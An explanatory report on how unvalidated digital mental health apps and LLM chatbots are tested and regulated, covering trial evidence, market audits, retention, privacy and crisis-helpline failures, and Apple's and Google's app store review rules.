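# Regulating Unvalidated Digital Mental Health Tools Before and After Generative AI

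## Digital mental health tools and the ways they can be checked

A digital mental health tool is software that people use, or that companies offer, to improve mental health. The term covers mood diaries, meditation courses, treatments that doctors prescribe and chatbots that people confide in. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, put the number of mental health apps in the tens of thousands in a briefing for its outside advisers, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). Companies sell most of these apps as wellness products, which the FDA does not review. By the time of the briefing, the agency had authorized fewer than twenty mental health products as medical devices, none of which used AI.

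A newer group of products runs on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn the patterns of human language from very large amounts of text and compose their own replies. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* of November 2026. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress.)

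Only research can establish whether a digital mental health tool helps its users. Whether the law requires that research before a tool goes on sale depends a good deal on the kind of tool and how its maker describes it.

### Six kinds of product

The simplest kind of digital mental health tool is the self-help app, which gives users fixed content to work through alone. 7Mind, a German app, teaches mindfulness meditation through courses and short exercises on topics such as falling asleep, and sends reminders.

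Some chatbots converse with users through scripted replies. In its early years, Wysa sorted what a user typed into categories and picked an answer that people had written beforehand. Such a program can misread the user badly, but it cannot generate new sentences.

A prescription digital therapeutic is software that a regulator has authorized as a treatment and that clinicians prescribe. One example is Rejoyn, which FDA (2024) described when clearing it for sale as a six-week phone program for adults with major depression who already take an antidepressant. It combines 18 memory exercises that use emotional faces with 18 short lessons in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that teaches people to notice and change the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going.

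An LLM therapy tool is a product that runs on a large language model and that its maker offers specifically for mental health support or treatment. One example is Therabot, from researchers at Dartmouth College. Companion chatbots, such as Replika, play the role of a friend or partner, and some characters on these services call themselves therapists. The Congressional Research Service (2026) distinguishes companion chatbots from general-purpose chatbots, which people use for companionship even though companies neither design nor market them for it. ChatGPT is the best known general-purpose chatbot. More than half of Americans have used it or a rival such as Gemini, Claude or Copilot, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*.

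Therabot, Replika and ChatGPT might well give similar answers to someone who typed "I can't stop worrying". The products differ most clearly in what their makers say they are for.

### From no study to independent replication

For a patient's purposes, a tool is validated when controlled studies of the product itself have shown that it helps the people its maker offers it to, and have also measured harms. Few products reach that standard in one step, so it helps to think of the evidence in stages.

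At the lowest level of evidence, a tool has not been studied. Makers of such tools often point out that their app uses CBT, which has a long record of trials, but those trials tested the therapy rather than the app, and the term "CBT" is used loosely. In *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses*, Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues (2026) looked for 34 therapeutic techniques in the apps from 169 trials and found between 0 and 28 in each. On average, 28% of people in the app groups had dropped out by the end of treatment, even though they had signed up for a study.

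The next level of evidence is the uncontrolled pilot, in which a company gives the app to some users, measures their symptoms before and after, and reports the improvement. But people tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many would have felt better a month or two later anyway. Without a control group, the pilot can't separate that recovery from the app's effect.

In a randomized trial, researchers assign people by chance to an app or to a comparison group, called the control, and compare the two groups at the end. Because trials use different questionnaires, researchers usually convert the result to a common unit, the standardized effect size. This is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. It is called Cohen's *d*, or Hedges' *g* when corrected for small samples.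 By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Daylight, an app from the company Big Health that teaches CBT for anxiety, gives a number to work with. FDA (2024), in its clearance summary for the app, described a trial in 351 adults with generalized anxiety disorder, a condition of excessive worry on most days for six months or more. Half got Daylight and half got educational material about anxiety online. Ten weeks later the Daylight group scored 3.58 points lower, after statistical adjustment, on the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire that runs from 0 to 21. The standard deviation at the start was about 3.29 points, and

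*d* = 3.58 / 3.29 = 1.09,

which is the effect size in the summary. By week ten, however, the scores had spread out, because some people had recovered and others had not, and the standard deviation had grown to about 4.59. Dividing by that figure gives 0.78. The patients and the 3.58 points are the same in both sums. Meta-analyses, which pool many trials, generally use the later spread, so it would be a mistake to set the 1.09 directly beside the average of 0.26 for generalized anxiety that Linardon, Torous and colleagues, in *Current evidence on the efficacy of mental health smartphone apps*, calculated from app trials.

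The choice of control matters even more than the choice of divisor. The cheapest control is a waiting list, whose members get the app after the trial. Of the 167 comparison groups that Kraiss and colleagues analysed, 60 were waiting lists. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) compared 141 trials that used a waiting list with 195 that used ordinary care. Therapy had an average effect of 0.95 against waiting lists and 0.63 against ordinary care. The treated patients improved by about as much in both sets of trials, but the controls improved by 0.64 standard deviations in ordinary care and by only 0.37 on waiting lists.

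Some of that gap is no distortion, since ordinary care often includes real treatment. The rest is harder to pin down. Cuijpers and colleagues mention the suggestion that people who know help is coming put off changing anything until it arrives. Waiting-list members also know that they have received nothing, while app users know that they have received something, and both groups usually rate their own symptoms. Hope and attention can therefore raise the app's score before any of its exercises has done any work. (The 0.37 also shows what is wrong with the uncontrolled pilot, which would have credited all of it to the product.)

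These were trials of depression treatment with a human helper, so the exact figures may not carry over to apps that people use alone, though the direction seems to. Linardon and colleagues also found larger effects against inactive controls than against placebo or usual care, as The Mental Elf's *Apps for depression and anxiety* reports. One German trial shows the difference within a single experiment. In *Mobile App–Guided Exposure Therapy for Panic Disorder With and Without Agoraphobia*, Guth, Wiebe and colleagues (2025) assigned 111 adults with panic disorder to Mindable, an app that guides them through exercises in facing their fears, to the meditation app 7Mind, or to a waiting list. After five weeks, Mindable had outperformed the waiting list with an effect size of 0.55, but it had not significantly outperformed 7Mind, which does not specifically target panic. With 37 people in each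 group, the trial could easily have missed a modest advantage, and more Mindable users than 7Mind users improved by a reliable margin (35% against 6%). Still, if the researchers had left out the meditation group, they would have had a clear success to report.

A sham control is a comparison app that looks like the real one but lacks the part its designers think produces the benefit. It is meant to account for the effects of hope and attention. In Rejoyn's trial, the sham group did a memory task with shapes instead of emotional faces. The task took the same time and attention, but the sham group did not get the CBT lessons. Trials in this field need such designs because people with psychiatric conditions respond strongly to placebos, according to the FDA's briefing. Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues pooled 32 trials in *Magnitude of the Digital Placebo Effect and Its Moderators* (2025) and found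 that sham users' anxiety scores improved by 0.28 standard deviations. They reported an improvement of 0.44 for depression in *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms* (2026). Both numbers measure change over time within the sham group, so they include natural recovery as well as any placebo effect.

Sham controls also vary in quality. Some designers replace the active part with neutral material, some delete it, and some leave a weaker dose of the treatment, which makes the real product look less effective than it is. In many of the trials in the depression analysis, only the investigators were blinded, and participants could know which version they had. Daylight's control, which was educational material, fell between a waiting list and a sham. In earlier research, people had rated this material as slightly more credible than the app but expected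 less relief from it (32% against 39%).

The strongest check is replication by people with no stake in the result. *Digital Mental Health*, a review of products with FDA authorization, reports that an earlier trial of Daylight against a waiting list had several authors who worked for Big Health or owned part of it. It also notes that the trial may have tested a prototype rather than the version the agency later cleared. This second problem is specific to software, which its makers can alter at any time (Guth and colleagues had to freeze a version of Mindable for their study). In November 2025, the FDA's advisers discussed a hypothetical LLM therapy device. They thought that waiting lists "may not be ideal" as controls, and for a version that would work without a clinician they wanted long, high-quality trials by independent investigators, according to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital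 Health Advisory Committee* (2025).

Harms need to be counted at every level of testing. Daylight's trial recorded one case of worsening panic attacks that was probably due to the app, and three cases of thoughts of death or suicide that were possibly due to it. Counts like these are weak evidence of cause on their own, but a company can collect them only if it asks about harms.

### Who does the checking

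Six kinds of check may apply to a product, and a given product may meet all of them or hardly any.

- **App stores:** Apple's and Google's reviewers look at whether an app follows the store's own rules, on matters such as content, privacy and whether the software runs.
- **Device law:** Regulators such as the FDA examine whether a product that counts as a medical device is safe and effective enough for its stated purpose.
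- **Consumer protection:** Agencies such as the US Federal Trade Commission examine whether a company's advertising is truthful and whether it keeps its promises about users' data.
- **Professional licensing:** State authorities examine whether someone is practising medicine or therapy, or claiming to, without a licence.
- **Courts:** Judges and juries examine, once somebody sues, whether a company broke the law or is liable for an injury.
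- **Payers:** Insurers, public health programmes and employers examine whether a product is worth their money.

The checks on digital mental health tools overlap. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* (2026) describes a 2026 lawsuit that asks a court to apply California law on unlicensed medical advice to a chatbot. Payers may also rely on the device regulator's decisions. In 2024, Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, proposed to pay for digital mental health treatments that the FDA had cleared (Psychiatric Times, 2024). The checks also set very different standards. For example, some German health insurers and employers provide 7Mind, while German doctors can prescribe Mindable.

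Of the six, device law comes closest to requiring proof that a product works before people can buy it. But it applies only to medical devices, and whether software counts as one depends mainly on the purpose its maker presents for it, called its "intended use" in US law. Daylight went on sale in 2019 as an app to help people reduce worry and anxiety, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA OKs Digital Therapeutic for Generalized Anxiety Disorder*. Five years later, the FDA cleared a prescription version to treat generalized anxiety disorder. Descriptions of both versions include relaxation, cognitive restructuring and imagined exposure to feared events.

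Suppose a small company sells an app with eight weeks of cognitive behavioural exercises for worry. Its contents resemble those that *Efficacy of digital cognitive behavioural therapy for symptoms of generalised anxiety disorder*, a trial protocol, lists for Daylight. Users log their worries, confine them to a set half hour each day, practise relaxation, compare fearful predictions with what happened, and picture a feared event until it distresses them less. The text is fixed, no clinician is involved, and the company has run no study. If forty customers fill in the GAD-7 and their average score drops by four points, the company has a pilot, but it cannot tell how much of the drop would have happened without the app.

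In its store listing, the company can promise "calmer days in eight weeks" or say that the app treats generalized anxiety disorder. The app's code is the same either way, but only the second statement is a medical claim. The company could also replace the app's fixed text with an LLM that writes its own guidance, without changing the listing.

Apple and Google both opened their app stores in 2008. *Smartphones for Smarter Delivery of Mental Health Programs* (Donker, Petrie and colleagues, 2013) screened 5,464 abstracts for studies of mental health apps and included eight papers. The FDA authorized reSET, a prescription program for substance use disorder, in 2017, and Daylight was released to the public as an app for worry in 2019. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The FDA cleared Rejoyn in March 2024 and Daylight's prescription version that August, and its advisers met in November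 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. State legislatures considered around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). On November 20, 2026, GAO reported in "AI Chatbots and Mental Health" (GAO-27-109184) that the FDA had still not authorized any chatbot for mental health care.

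## How much of the app market had been tested

In 2018 and 2019, several research teams searched the app stores as a customer would and counted how many mental health apps had supporting evidence. Their figures describe the market before generative AI. Another team started from published trials, searched for the apps tested in them, and published its count in July 2026.

### What the listings claimed and what researchers had published

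Most buyers learn about an app mainly from its store description. Larsen, Huckvale and colleagues (2019), in *Using science to sell apps*, searched Google Play and Apple's store for five terms: depression, anxiety, schizophrenia, self-harm and substance use. They screened up to 40 of the top results for each term in each store and kept 73 consumer apps. Of these, 47 (64%) claimed to detect a condition or to improve symptoms, mood or self-management, and 32 used scientific language to support their use. Only one description cited a published paper, which was about a questionnaire. Only two offered evidence about the app itself. One mentioned a pilot study, and the other mentioned data showing that users regularly felt better afterwards.

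Twenty-four of the apps named a specific technique, so the team searched the research literature for evidence on each pairing of technique and condition. They found good support for 26 of the 49 pairings, unclear evidence for 13 and none for 10. CBT for depression or anxiety came up most often and had good support. Binaural beats, in which each ear hears a slightly different tone, came up second most often, and the team found no evidence for them.

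These numbers count only the evidence a buyer could find in an app's listing, and a developer might have run a good trial without mentioning it there. Lau, O'Daffer and colleagues (2020), in *Android and iPhone Mobile Apps for Psychosocial Wellness and Stress Management*, searched the literature for each app by name. In September 2018 they entered 14 everyday search terms, such as "stress", "mood" and "hope", screened the first 100 results for each, and ended up with 1,009 free English-language apps. Another 114 had disappeared from the stores when they checked again three months later. Only 21 of the 1,009 (2.08%) had any peer-reviewed study with original data.

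Even that count is generous, because it includes feasibility studies, which test whether people can use an app and like it. Sixteen apps, or 1.6%, had a published study of whether the app worked. Of the 19 randomized trials among those studies, six tested the meditation app Headspace. Users of all 16 apps showed some improvement, but unfavorable results may be missing. Companies gain nothing by publishing failures, and Lau and colleagues warn that studies with null results are less likely to be published.

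Many of these apps arguably never needed a trial. The most common feature was inspirational quotes, which 23% of the apps offered, and developers had designed only 47 of the 1,009 for people with psychological disorders. But supporting research was also rare among apps that promised treatment. *The Digital Psychiatrist* (Marshall, Dunstan and Bartik, 2019) found, judging by store descriptions, that 3.41% of apps claiming to treat anxiety or depression had research to justify their claims, most of it done by people involved in developing the apps.

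In the newest count, *Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps*, Bell, Linardon and colleagues (2026) identified 81 distinct apps from 110 controlled studies of self-guided apps in people with a diagnosis or raised symptoms. The public could get 42 of them, 18 were definitely unavailable, and the team could not trace the other 21. Of the 42 available apps, only 17 were free to download and use without conditions. Nine more, including Daylight, were free but needed an access code.

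Those 42 apps are about 0.4% of the estimated 10,000 mental health apps on sale. This share is lower than the earlier figures partly because Bell and colleagues required a controlled study. Both numbers are also uncertain. The team searched the stores of English-speaking countries, so they may have missed apps sold only elsewhere, and using the FDA's estimate of tens of thousands of apps would lower the share further. Still, none of these counts, made over eight years with quite different methods, puts the tested share above 4%.

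Bell and colleagues also checked whether apps with better evidence were more likely to be available. They found no association between availability and study quality, and no significant difference in effect size between available and unavailable apps. Trial results do not seem to determine which apps reach the public and stay available.

### What happened when researchers tested the apps

The number of trials grew quickly after the first audits. About two-thirds of the 176 trials that Linardon and colleagues pooled date from 2020 to 2023, according to The Mental Elf. The average effect size was 0.28 for depression and 0.26 for generalized anxiety. The number needed to treat, meaning how many people must use an app for one more to benefit than would have in the control group, was 11.5 for depression and 12.4 for anxiety. If these estimates are right, one more person benefiting for every twelve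 or so users is a respectable result for a product that costs almost nothing to copy.

This figure may be too high, because only 6% of the trials met all five criteria for low risk of bias. Results for other conditions varied widely and were often based on very few trials: 0.52 for social anxiety (10 trials), 0.12 for post-traumatic stress (17) and 0.90 for fear of heights (2).

Kulke, Fuhrmann and colleagues (2025) looked more narrowly at apps used without any other treatment by adults with a diagnosis or raised symptoms. HealthManagement.org's *Standalone mental health apps improve symptoms* summarizes their analysis of 72 trials with 21,702 participants. The controls were all inactive, which here meant waiting lists, information or sham apps. The apps helped with depression, anxiety and sleep problems but had no significant effect on suicidal thoughts, self-injury, alcohol misuse or smoking.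 The researchers also found signs that unfavourable trials were missing from the literature on depression and anxiety. When they adjusted for this, both effects became small, while the effect on sleep held up.

Neither analysis separates the apps that people can actually get from those that never left the laboratory. Bell and colleagues did separate them, and their results for the available apps depend heavily on the comparison:

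| Comparison for publicly available apps | Number of comparisons | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All controls | 52 | 0.33 | 0.19 to 0.47 |
| Passive controls, such as waiting lists | 38 | 0.43 | 0.32 to 0.55 |
| Active controls, such as another digital program, educational material or usual care | 15 | 0.01 | −0.21 to 0.24 |

The 0.01 means that people who used the apps ended up, on average, about as well off as people who got something else, not that the apps did nothing. It comes from only fifteen comparisons, including a Chinese trial with 4,052 participants in which an insomnia app did worse than its control, by 0.54. The confidence interval, which is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, leaves room for a small real advantage. Apps that were not available did better against active controls, at 0.38. One of the tentative explanations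 Bell and colleagues offer is that developers may sacrifice some of an app's effect to make it easier and more engaging to use when they adapt it for the market.

Study quality had barely improved. Bell and colleagues rated 11 of the 110 studies at low risk of bias, 84 as raising some concerns and 15 at high risk. A frequent problem was that participants who rated their own symptoms knew which group they were in.

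Effects also varied widely around these averages. A trial of Headspace in young people found an effect of 0.14 against a passive control, and one of Calm, another popular meditation app, found 0.05 for sleep. ZeroPhobia, a Dutch app for phobias, had an effect of 0.97. Bell and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the estimated range in which the true effect in a new trial of a similar app would probably fall. For available apps it ran from −0.60 to 1.27, or from clearly worse than the control to better than most psychotherapy. The fact that apps work on average is therefore very weak evidence that a particular untested app works.

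### From a download to sustained use

Trials also make apps look better than they are because participants have agreed to take part, researchers contact them, and some are paid for completing assessments. In *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps*, Baumel, Muench and colleagues (2019) studied how people use apps outside trials. They examined 93 free Android apps for anxiety, depression or emotional well-being, each with at least 10,000 installs. They used figures from SimilarWeb, which records app use on the phones of consenting users, rather than buying data from the developers.

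Retention figures existed for 59 of the apps. In the median app, 69.4% of the people who opened it on the day they installed it opened it again the next day. That share fell to 3.9% on day 15 and 3.3% on day 30. Day-30 retention was 6.1% for mood trackers and diaries, 4.7% for meditation apps, and 0% for the median breathing app.

These percentages count people who opened the app on that day, so someone who used it every Sunday would usually not be counted. Baumel and colleagues also point out that a person who has learned a breathing exercise may have no further use for the app. Developers have reported much better figures for some products. The makers of PTSD Coach, an app for post-traumatic stress, found that 41.6% of users were still using it after a month. But even in trials, up to 60% of participants do not complete all the modules, according to a later meta-analysis, *Association between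 user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps*.

Lau's and Baumel's teams both searched the stores in autumn 2018, so it is reasonable to combine their figures. Suppose that downloads spread evenly over all apps, that tested apps keep their users as well as the median app does, and that opening an app on day 30 counts as sustained use. Then the share of downloads that lead to sustained use of a tested app is

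0.0208 × 0.033 = 0.00069,

or about 7 in every 10,000. With the 0.4% from Bell and colleagues in place of the 2.08%, it would be between 1 and 2.

The first assumption is plainly wrong, however. A few apps get most of the downloads, and some of those few have studies behind them: Headspace and Calm both appeared on the stores' popularity lists. Baumel and colleagues made a preliminary tally of 323 apps, in which the eight largest accounted for at least 50 million of some 92 million installs, or 54%. Suppose, generously, that researchers had tested all eight. The sum then becomes

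0.54 × 0.033 = 0.018,

or about 180 in every 10,000. If every download were of a tested app, it would be 330.

The answer could therefore be 7 or 180, depending on which apps people download, so the share of apps tested is a poor guide to the share of use that involves tested apps. Retention sets a firmer limit. At the median retention rate, at least 96% of downloads would not lead to sustained use even if every app on sale had a trial. The result should be discounted further because "tested" here means only that someone had published a study, and the Headspace and Calm results above show how small the measured benefit can be. However, the calculation also counts as a failure anyone who used an app for ten days, slept better and deleted it.

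### Whether an untested app does any harm

A defender of the market could accept all of this and still see no problem, since nobody demands a randomized trial of a self-help book. An untested app may well contain sound material. Half of the technique pairings that Larsen and colleagues checked were sound, and Kraiss and colleagues found that many common ingredients, including relaxation and psychoeducation, were associated with improvement in depression and anxiety. The average available app with a trial did no better than active alternatives, so a user who picks an untested one may not be giving up much. If it does not help, the user has lost a few minutes and perhaps a subscription fee.

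This is a good but incomplete reply about the benefits. Trial results vary widely, so an app's resemblance to a tested app is weak evidence that it works similarly.

The claim that the apps pose little risk is easier to check. In *Suicide prevention and depression apps' suicide risk assessment and management*, Martinengo, Van Galen and colleagues (2019) assessed 69 apps available in app stores in January 2019, using a 50-question checklist based on clinical guidelines. Of these apps, 46 were for suicide prevention, 20 for managing depression and three for both. Five offered all six strategies that the guidelines recommend, which include making a safety plan and giving access to emergency counselling.

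The researchers also checked the crisis helpline numbers and found that six of the 69 apps gave a wrong one: it did not exist, did not connect, or led to an organization offering treatments without evidence. Two of these apps had more than a million downloads each. Given the retention figures, most of those downloads probably led to little use, but someone who opens an app only once, in a crisis, still needs a working number. The researchers reported the errors to the developers, who corrected them in two popular apps.

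Eight of the apps included chatbots, all of which began by telling users not to rely on them if they felt suicidal. When the researchers typed "I just feel like dying now", every chatbot asked whether the user was having suicidal thoughts and offered a helpline. When they typed "I am very sad and hopeless", none asked more about it. Apps not specifically about suicide often left the subject out. *Self-guided Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Apps for Depression*, a later audit of 98 apps, found that only 34 listed crisis resources or asked about suicide risk.

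These findings show a risk of harm but not how many people were harmed. Martinengo and colleagues did not trace anyone who had called a nonworking helpline number, and most of the apps they examined did give emergency contacts. None of these audits measured how often people put off seeing a clinician because they had an app, which might be the greater harm. The defender's reply is therefore fairly convincing for a meditation timer. It is much weaker for an app that people with depression or suicidal thoughts are encouraged to depend on, especially since Kulke and colleagues found no reliable effect on suicidal thoughts even among apps that had been tested in trials.

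Apps that are otherwise harmless or even helpful can still put users' privacy at risk. Huckvale, Torous and Larsen (2019), in *Assessment of the Data Sharing and Privacy Practices of Smartphone Apps*, took the top ten search results for depression and for smoking cessation in the American and Australian app stores, 36 apps in all. They read the privacy policies, then used each app on a test phone while intercepting everything it transmitted, including encrypted traffic. Thirty-three apps sent data to outside companies, including 29 that sent it to Google or Facebook.

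Of the 36 apps, 17 shared data without properly telling users. Nine had no privacy policy, five had a policy that did not mention the sharing, and three had a policy stating that it would not happen.

The apps sent little intimate data. Huckvale and colleagues saw no full names, birth dates or medical records, though two apps passed on health details that users had entered, such as notes about substance use. The apps most often sent an advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognize the same phone across different apps. A company that receives this code from a depression app can infer something about the phone's owner and connect it with whatever else it knows about them. The researchers did not test whether advertisers used the data this way, and their sample was small and dates from January 2018.

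A clinical trial would probably not have caught either problem. Researchers who compare depression scores have no particular reason to dial the helpline or intercept the phone's traffic, so an app can have good trial results and still have both problems. Martinengo and colleagues point out that developers and app stores could easily have verified the helpline numbers before the apps went on sale.

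## What app stores check before a mental health app goes on sale

Developers must submit every app to Apple or Google before it can appear in that company's store. Reviewers can open the app, read its description and reject it, which gives them a chance to catch faults such as a wrong helpline number. But the companies' written rules for health apps deal mostly with privacy, honesty and physical safety. Neither company generally requires evidence that a mental health app improves users' mental health.

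### From submission to approval

A developer sends Apple the finished app, its description and screenshots, a privacy policy, answers to an age-rating questionnaire and notes for the reviewer. If users need an account, Apple's *App Review Guidelines* also require the developer to supply a working login and keep the app's servers running. The reviewer sees roughly what a new customer would. Apple refuses apps that crash, contain placeholder text, have hidden features or lack something the developer promised.

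Apple's rule 1.4.1 covers medical apps. In the February 6, 2026 version, Apple warns that apps people could use for diagnosis or treatment "may be reviewed with greater scrutiny". Apple introduced that phrase in September 2016, as Out-Law reported at the time. Developers who claim that an app accurately measures something such as blood pressure must disclose their data and method, and Apple rejects the app if nobody can validate them. Developers should also remind users to check with a doctor and send Apple a link to any regulatory clearance the app has.

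These requirements are about accuracy, so they don't apply to a course of CBT exercises, which measures nothing. Apple comes closest to asking for proof of benefit in rule 2.3.7, which forbids app subtitles that "make unverifiable product claims". Apple is stricter about research and requires any app that conducts health research on people to have approval from an independent ethics board. A company therefore needs the board's approval to study its anxiety course on its users, but not to sell the course.

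Google requires every developer to declare on a form which health features an app has, even if it has none, as Google's *Provide information for the Health apps declaration form* explains. The form has been compulsory since August 31, 2024. It lists "Stress Management, Relaxation, Mental Acuity" under health and fitness and "Mental and Behavioral Health" under medical, and it has a separate category for regulated medical devices. Google checks the answers when it reviews the app.

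Google's *Health Content and Services*, the policy that applies in 2026, bans health functions that are "misleading or potentially harmful" and misleading claims that contradict medical consensus. Makers of medical devices must prove their authorization only "upon request". All other health apps must state in their descriptions that they are not medical devices and do not diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any condition. Google's *Health app categories and additional information* advises developers who make a health claim to tell users what it is based on, such as evidence or standards, but only as a best practice.

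The same Google health policy forbids apps, when promoting supplements or other substances that lack government approval, from implying that they work against a particular disease. So an app cannot advertise an unapproved supplement as effective against anxiety, but no equivalent rule covers an app that is itself the treatment.

Developers can appeal a refusal. After approval, Apple may still remove an app for hidden features, and it treats large numbers of complaints and refund requests as signs of poor quality. MacRumors' *App Store Review Guidelines* reports that in June 2026 Apple added that it may remove apps in oversaturated categories if they are not updated or improved, or do not attract customers. If Apple counted meditation or mood tracking among those categories, a well-tested app with few users would be at more risk of removal than a popular but untested one.

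The review stops a lot of bad software. Apple reported on its developer news page in October 2026 that it had blocked more than 150,000 apps with safety issues the year before and closed more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. It did not say how many of the blocked apps were health apps.

### The worry app in review

The untested eight-week worry app described earlier would probably pass both reviews if its listing promised "calmer days in eight weeks". Its developer would choose stress management on Google's form, add the disclaimer, link to a privacy policy and tell users to consult a professional. A strict Apple reviewer might object to the promise in the subtitle. In the longer description, the promise would only have to reflect what the app does, and the app contains eight weeks of exercises meant to calm people.

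If the listing said that the app treats generalized anxiety disorder, Google would require the developer either to declare the app a regulated device or to include a disclaimer that it treats nothing, which would contradict the listing. Apple might ask for regulatory clearance. The easiest solution would be to change the listing's wording back to "calmer days".

In *App Rejected for Diabetes Risk Assessment*, a 2026 post on Apple's developer forum, a developer says Apple repeatedly rejected an app that estimates the risk of diabetes. The app cited published research and carried disclaimers, but Apple wanted approval from health authorities in every country where it would be available. The developer asked whether there was a recommended way to present the app as a wellness or educational tool instead.

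In another post, *Repeated Guideline 1.4.1 Rejections*, a developer says Apple's reviewer classified an app's message to users that it was "here and ready to listen" as medical advice. Both posts give only the developer's side and may leave out some of the reviewers' reasons. Still, they suggest that Apple sometimes enforces its medical rule strictly, based on an app's wording and apparent purpose.

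Since March 2026, Apple has also asked developers directly whether their app is a regulated medical device. The question applies to apps available in the US, the UK or the European Economic Area if they are in the Health & Fitness or Medical category or contain frequent medical information. Developers must answer before a new app goes on sale, and existing apps without an answer by early 2027 can't be updated until they have one. A developer who answers yes must supply a statement of the app's intended use, safety information, instructions and, outside the UK, a registration number, all of which Apple displays to customers. A developer who answers no only has to save the answer, according to Apple's *Declare regulated medical device status*.

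Google's *Preview* announced a similar "Medical Device" label for apps with EU certification, effective January 28, 2026. Such labels help buyers who want a regulated product, and a false declaration leaves a written record. But ORCHA's *Apple's new medical device labels* objects that "self-declaration is not assurance". ORCHA sells app assessments, so it gains if people agree, but the objection is sound. Even a truthful declaration reveals little about the evidence for an app, because Apple's instructions count apps that their makers self-certified under European or British rules as well as apps that the FDA cleared.

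### How the stores classify chatbots

Neither store has a category for LLM therapy tools. Their makers fill in the same forms as the makers of a breathing timer, and the answers determine which labels and age limits apply. Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* sets a minimum rating of 9+ for apps with self-care advice and 16+ for apps with frequent medical or treatment information. Developers must account for chatbots in their answers, so a therapy chatbot could get either rating, depending on whether its maker regards the conversations as self-care or treatment.

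Apple introduced a rule for companion chatbots in November 2026. It now asks developers whether their app includes a virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content, and apps that do are rated 18+. Developers must answer for all apps by January 12, 2027. The rule does not cover companions that are presented as a friend or therapist without such content. Ratings have mattered more in Texas since June 4, 2026, when Apple had to start obtaining a parent's consent for minors' downloads on new accounts.

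App stores give general-purpose chatbots the least attention as health products. If the maker lists one under productivity and reports that medical information is infrequent, Apple never asks whether it is a medical device. Google sends its form to every developer, but the maker of an assistant that answers questions about everything may reasonably decide it has no health feature to declare.

Both companies have rules for AI in general. Apple requires apps to say when they share personal data with an outside AI company and to get explicit permission first. Google told developers in mid-2026 that its user data rules also apply to outside AI services. It also expects makers of chatbot apps to prevent offensive output in advance, according to the law firm Revera's *AI in Mobile Applications*. These rules would apply if the worry app's developer replaced the fixed text with an outside company's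 LLM, but they concern where users' data goes and whether the replies are offensive. A reply could encourage someone to avoid everything they feared, which is bad treatment for anxiety, without being offensive.

An LLM is also harder to review than fixed text. A reviewer could read all eight weeks of the original worry course, but can sample only a few of the conversations an LLM might produce. In October 2026 Apple tightened its rule against apps that change after approval, adding a warning about features that weren't in the version its reviewers saw. The rule clearly covers an app that adds a chatbot without telling Apple. It is less clear whether the rule covers a developer who replaces one model with another on its own servers, since the feature stays the same and only the answers change.

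### Stars, downloads and search results

If reviewers don't check whether an app helps, buyers might hope that other customers' ratings will tell them. Researchers have tested this by comparing star ratings with scores on the Mobile App Rating Scale (MARS), which covers engagement, functionality, appearance and the quality of information. They usually report a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when two measures are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly.

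*Users' Needs for Mental Health Apps* (2025) found no significant correlation between star ratings and any kind of content. The correlations were 0.16 for CBT, 0.20 for mindfulness and 0.10 for counselling or question-and-answer services. Scores on the user version of MARS did correlate with some of the same content, at 0.55 for counselling. A structured questionnaire seems to detect differences between apps that a star rating misses.

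*Mobile-based interventions for common mental disorders in youth* (2021) also found no significant correlation between star ratings and quality scores. But it covered only 15 apps, and in a sample that small a correlation must reach about 0.51 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. *Multipurpose Mobile Apps for Mental Health in Chinese App Stores* (2022) covered 40 apps and found no correlation with star ratings either. Downloads were a better guide to quality in that study, because the three apps with the highest quality scores were also the three most downloaded.

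The review *Smartphones in mental health* (2020) describes an older study in which Kertz and colleagues examined the 25 iPhone apps for anxiety and worry that users rated most highly. They found none with content consistent with evidence-based treatment. The review also notes that developers can pay people to write favourable app reviews.

Rickard, Kurt and Meade (2022) argue in *Systematic assessment of the quality and integrity of popular mental health smartphone apps* that app stores' search algorithms favour reviews, downloads and in-app purchases and appear to give little weight to safety or effectiveness.

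These findings suggest that star ratings are close to useless for choosing a mental health app, though download counts may be slightly informative. But MARS does not measure clinical outcomes, and an app can be attractive, well built and accurate and still do nothing for users' anxiety. The studies compared star ratings with expert judgments and app content. Comparing them with trial results would be a better test.

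### Attempts to grade apps from outside

Several organizations have tried to give buyers something better than star ratings. One Mind PsyberGuide, a nonprofit project, rated apps on their research, ease of use and privacy policies, according to *The Need for a Mental Health Technology Revolution in the COVID-19 Pandemic*. The American Psychiatric Association's model has five steps, including accessibility, integrity and clinical evidence. The MIND database, from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, uses about a hundred mostly factual questions based on that model, so people can filter apps by what matters to them without relying on an overall score.

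ORCHA gives each app an overall score out of 100, which combines its scores for clinical assurance, user experience and data privacy. ORCHA and Britain's National Health Service (NHS) set 65 as the minimum score for recommending an app to the public. *The Quality and Characteristics of Digital Mental Health Apps* reports a median overall score of 60 across 436 mental health apps, so most fell short. The median score was 75.2 for user experience but only 46.1 for clinical assurance, which suggests that developers had put more work into making the apps pleasant to use than into backing them with evidence. Apps in the tier for more clinical functions, such as treatment, had a lower median overall score (55) than those in the tier below (62).

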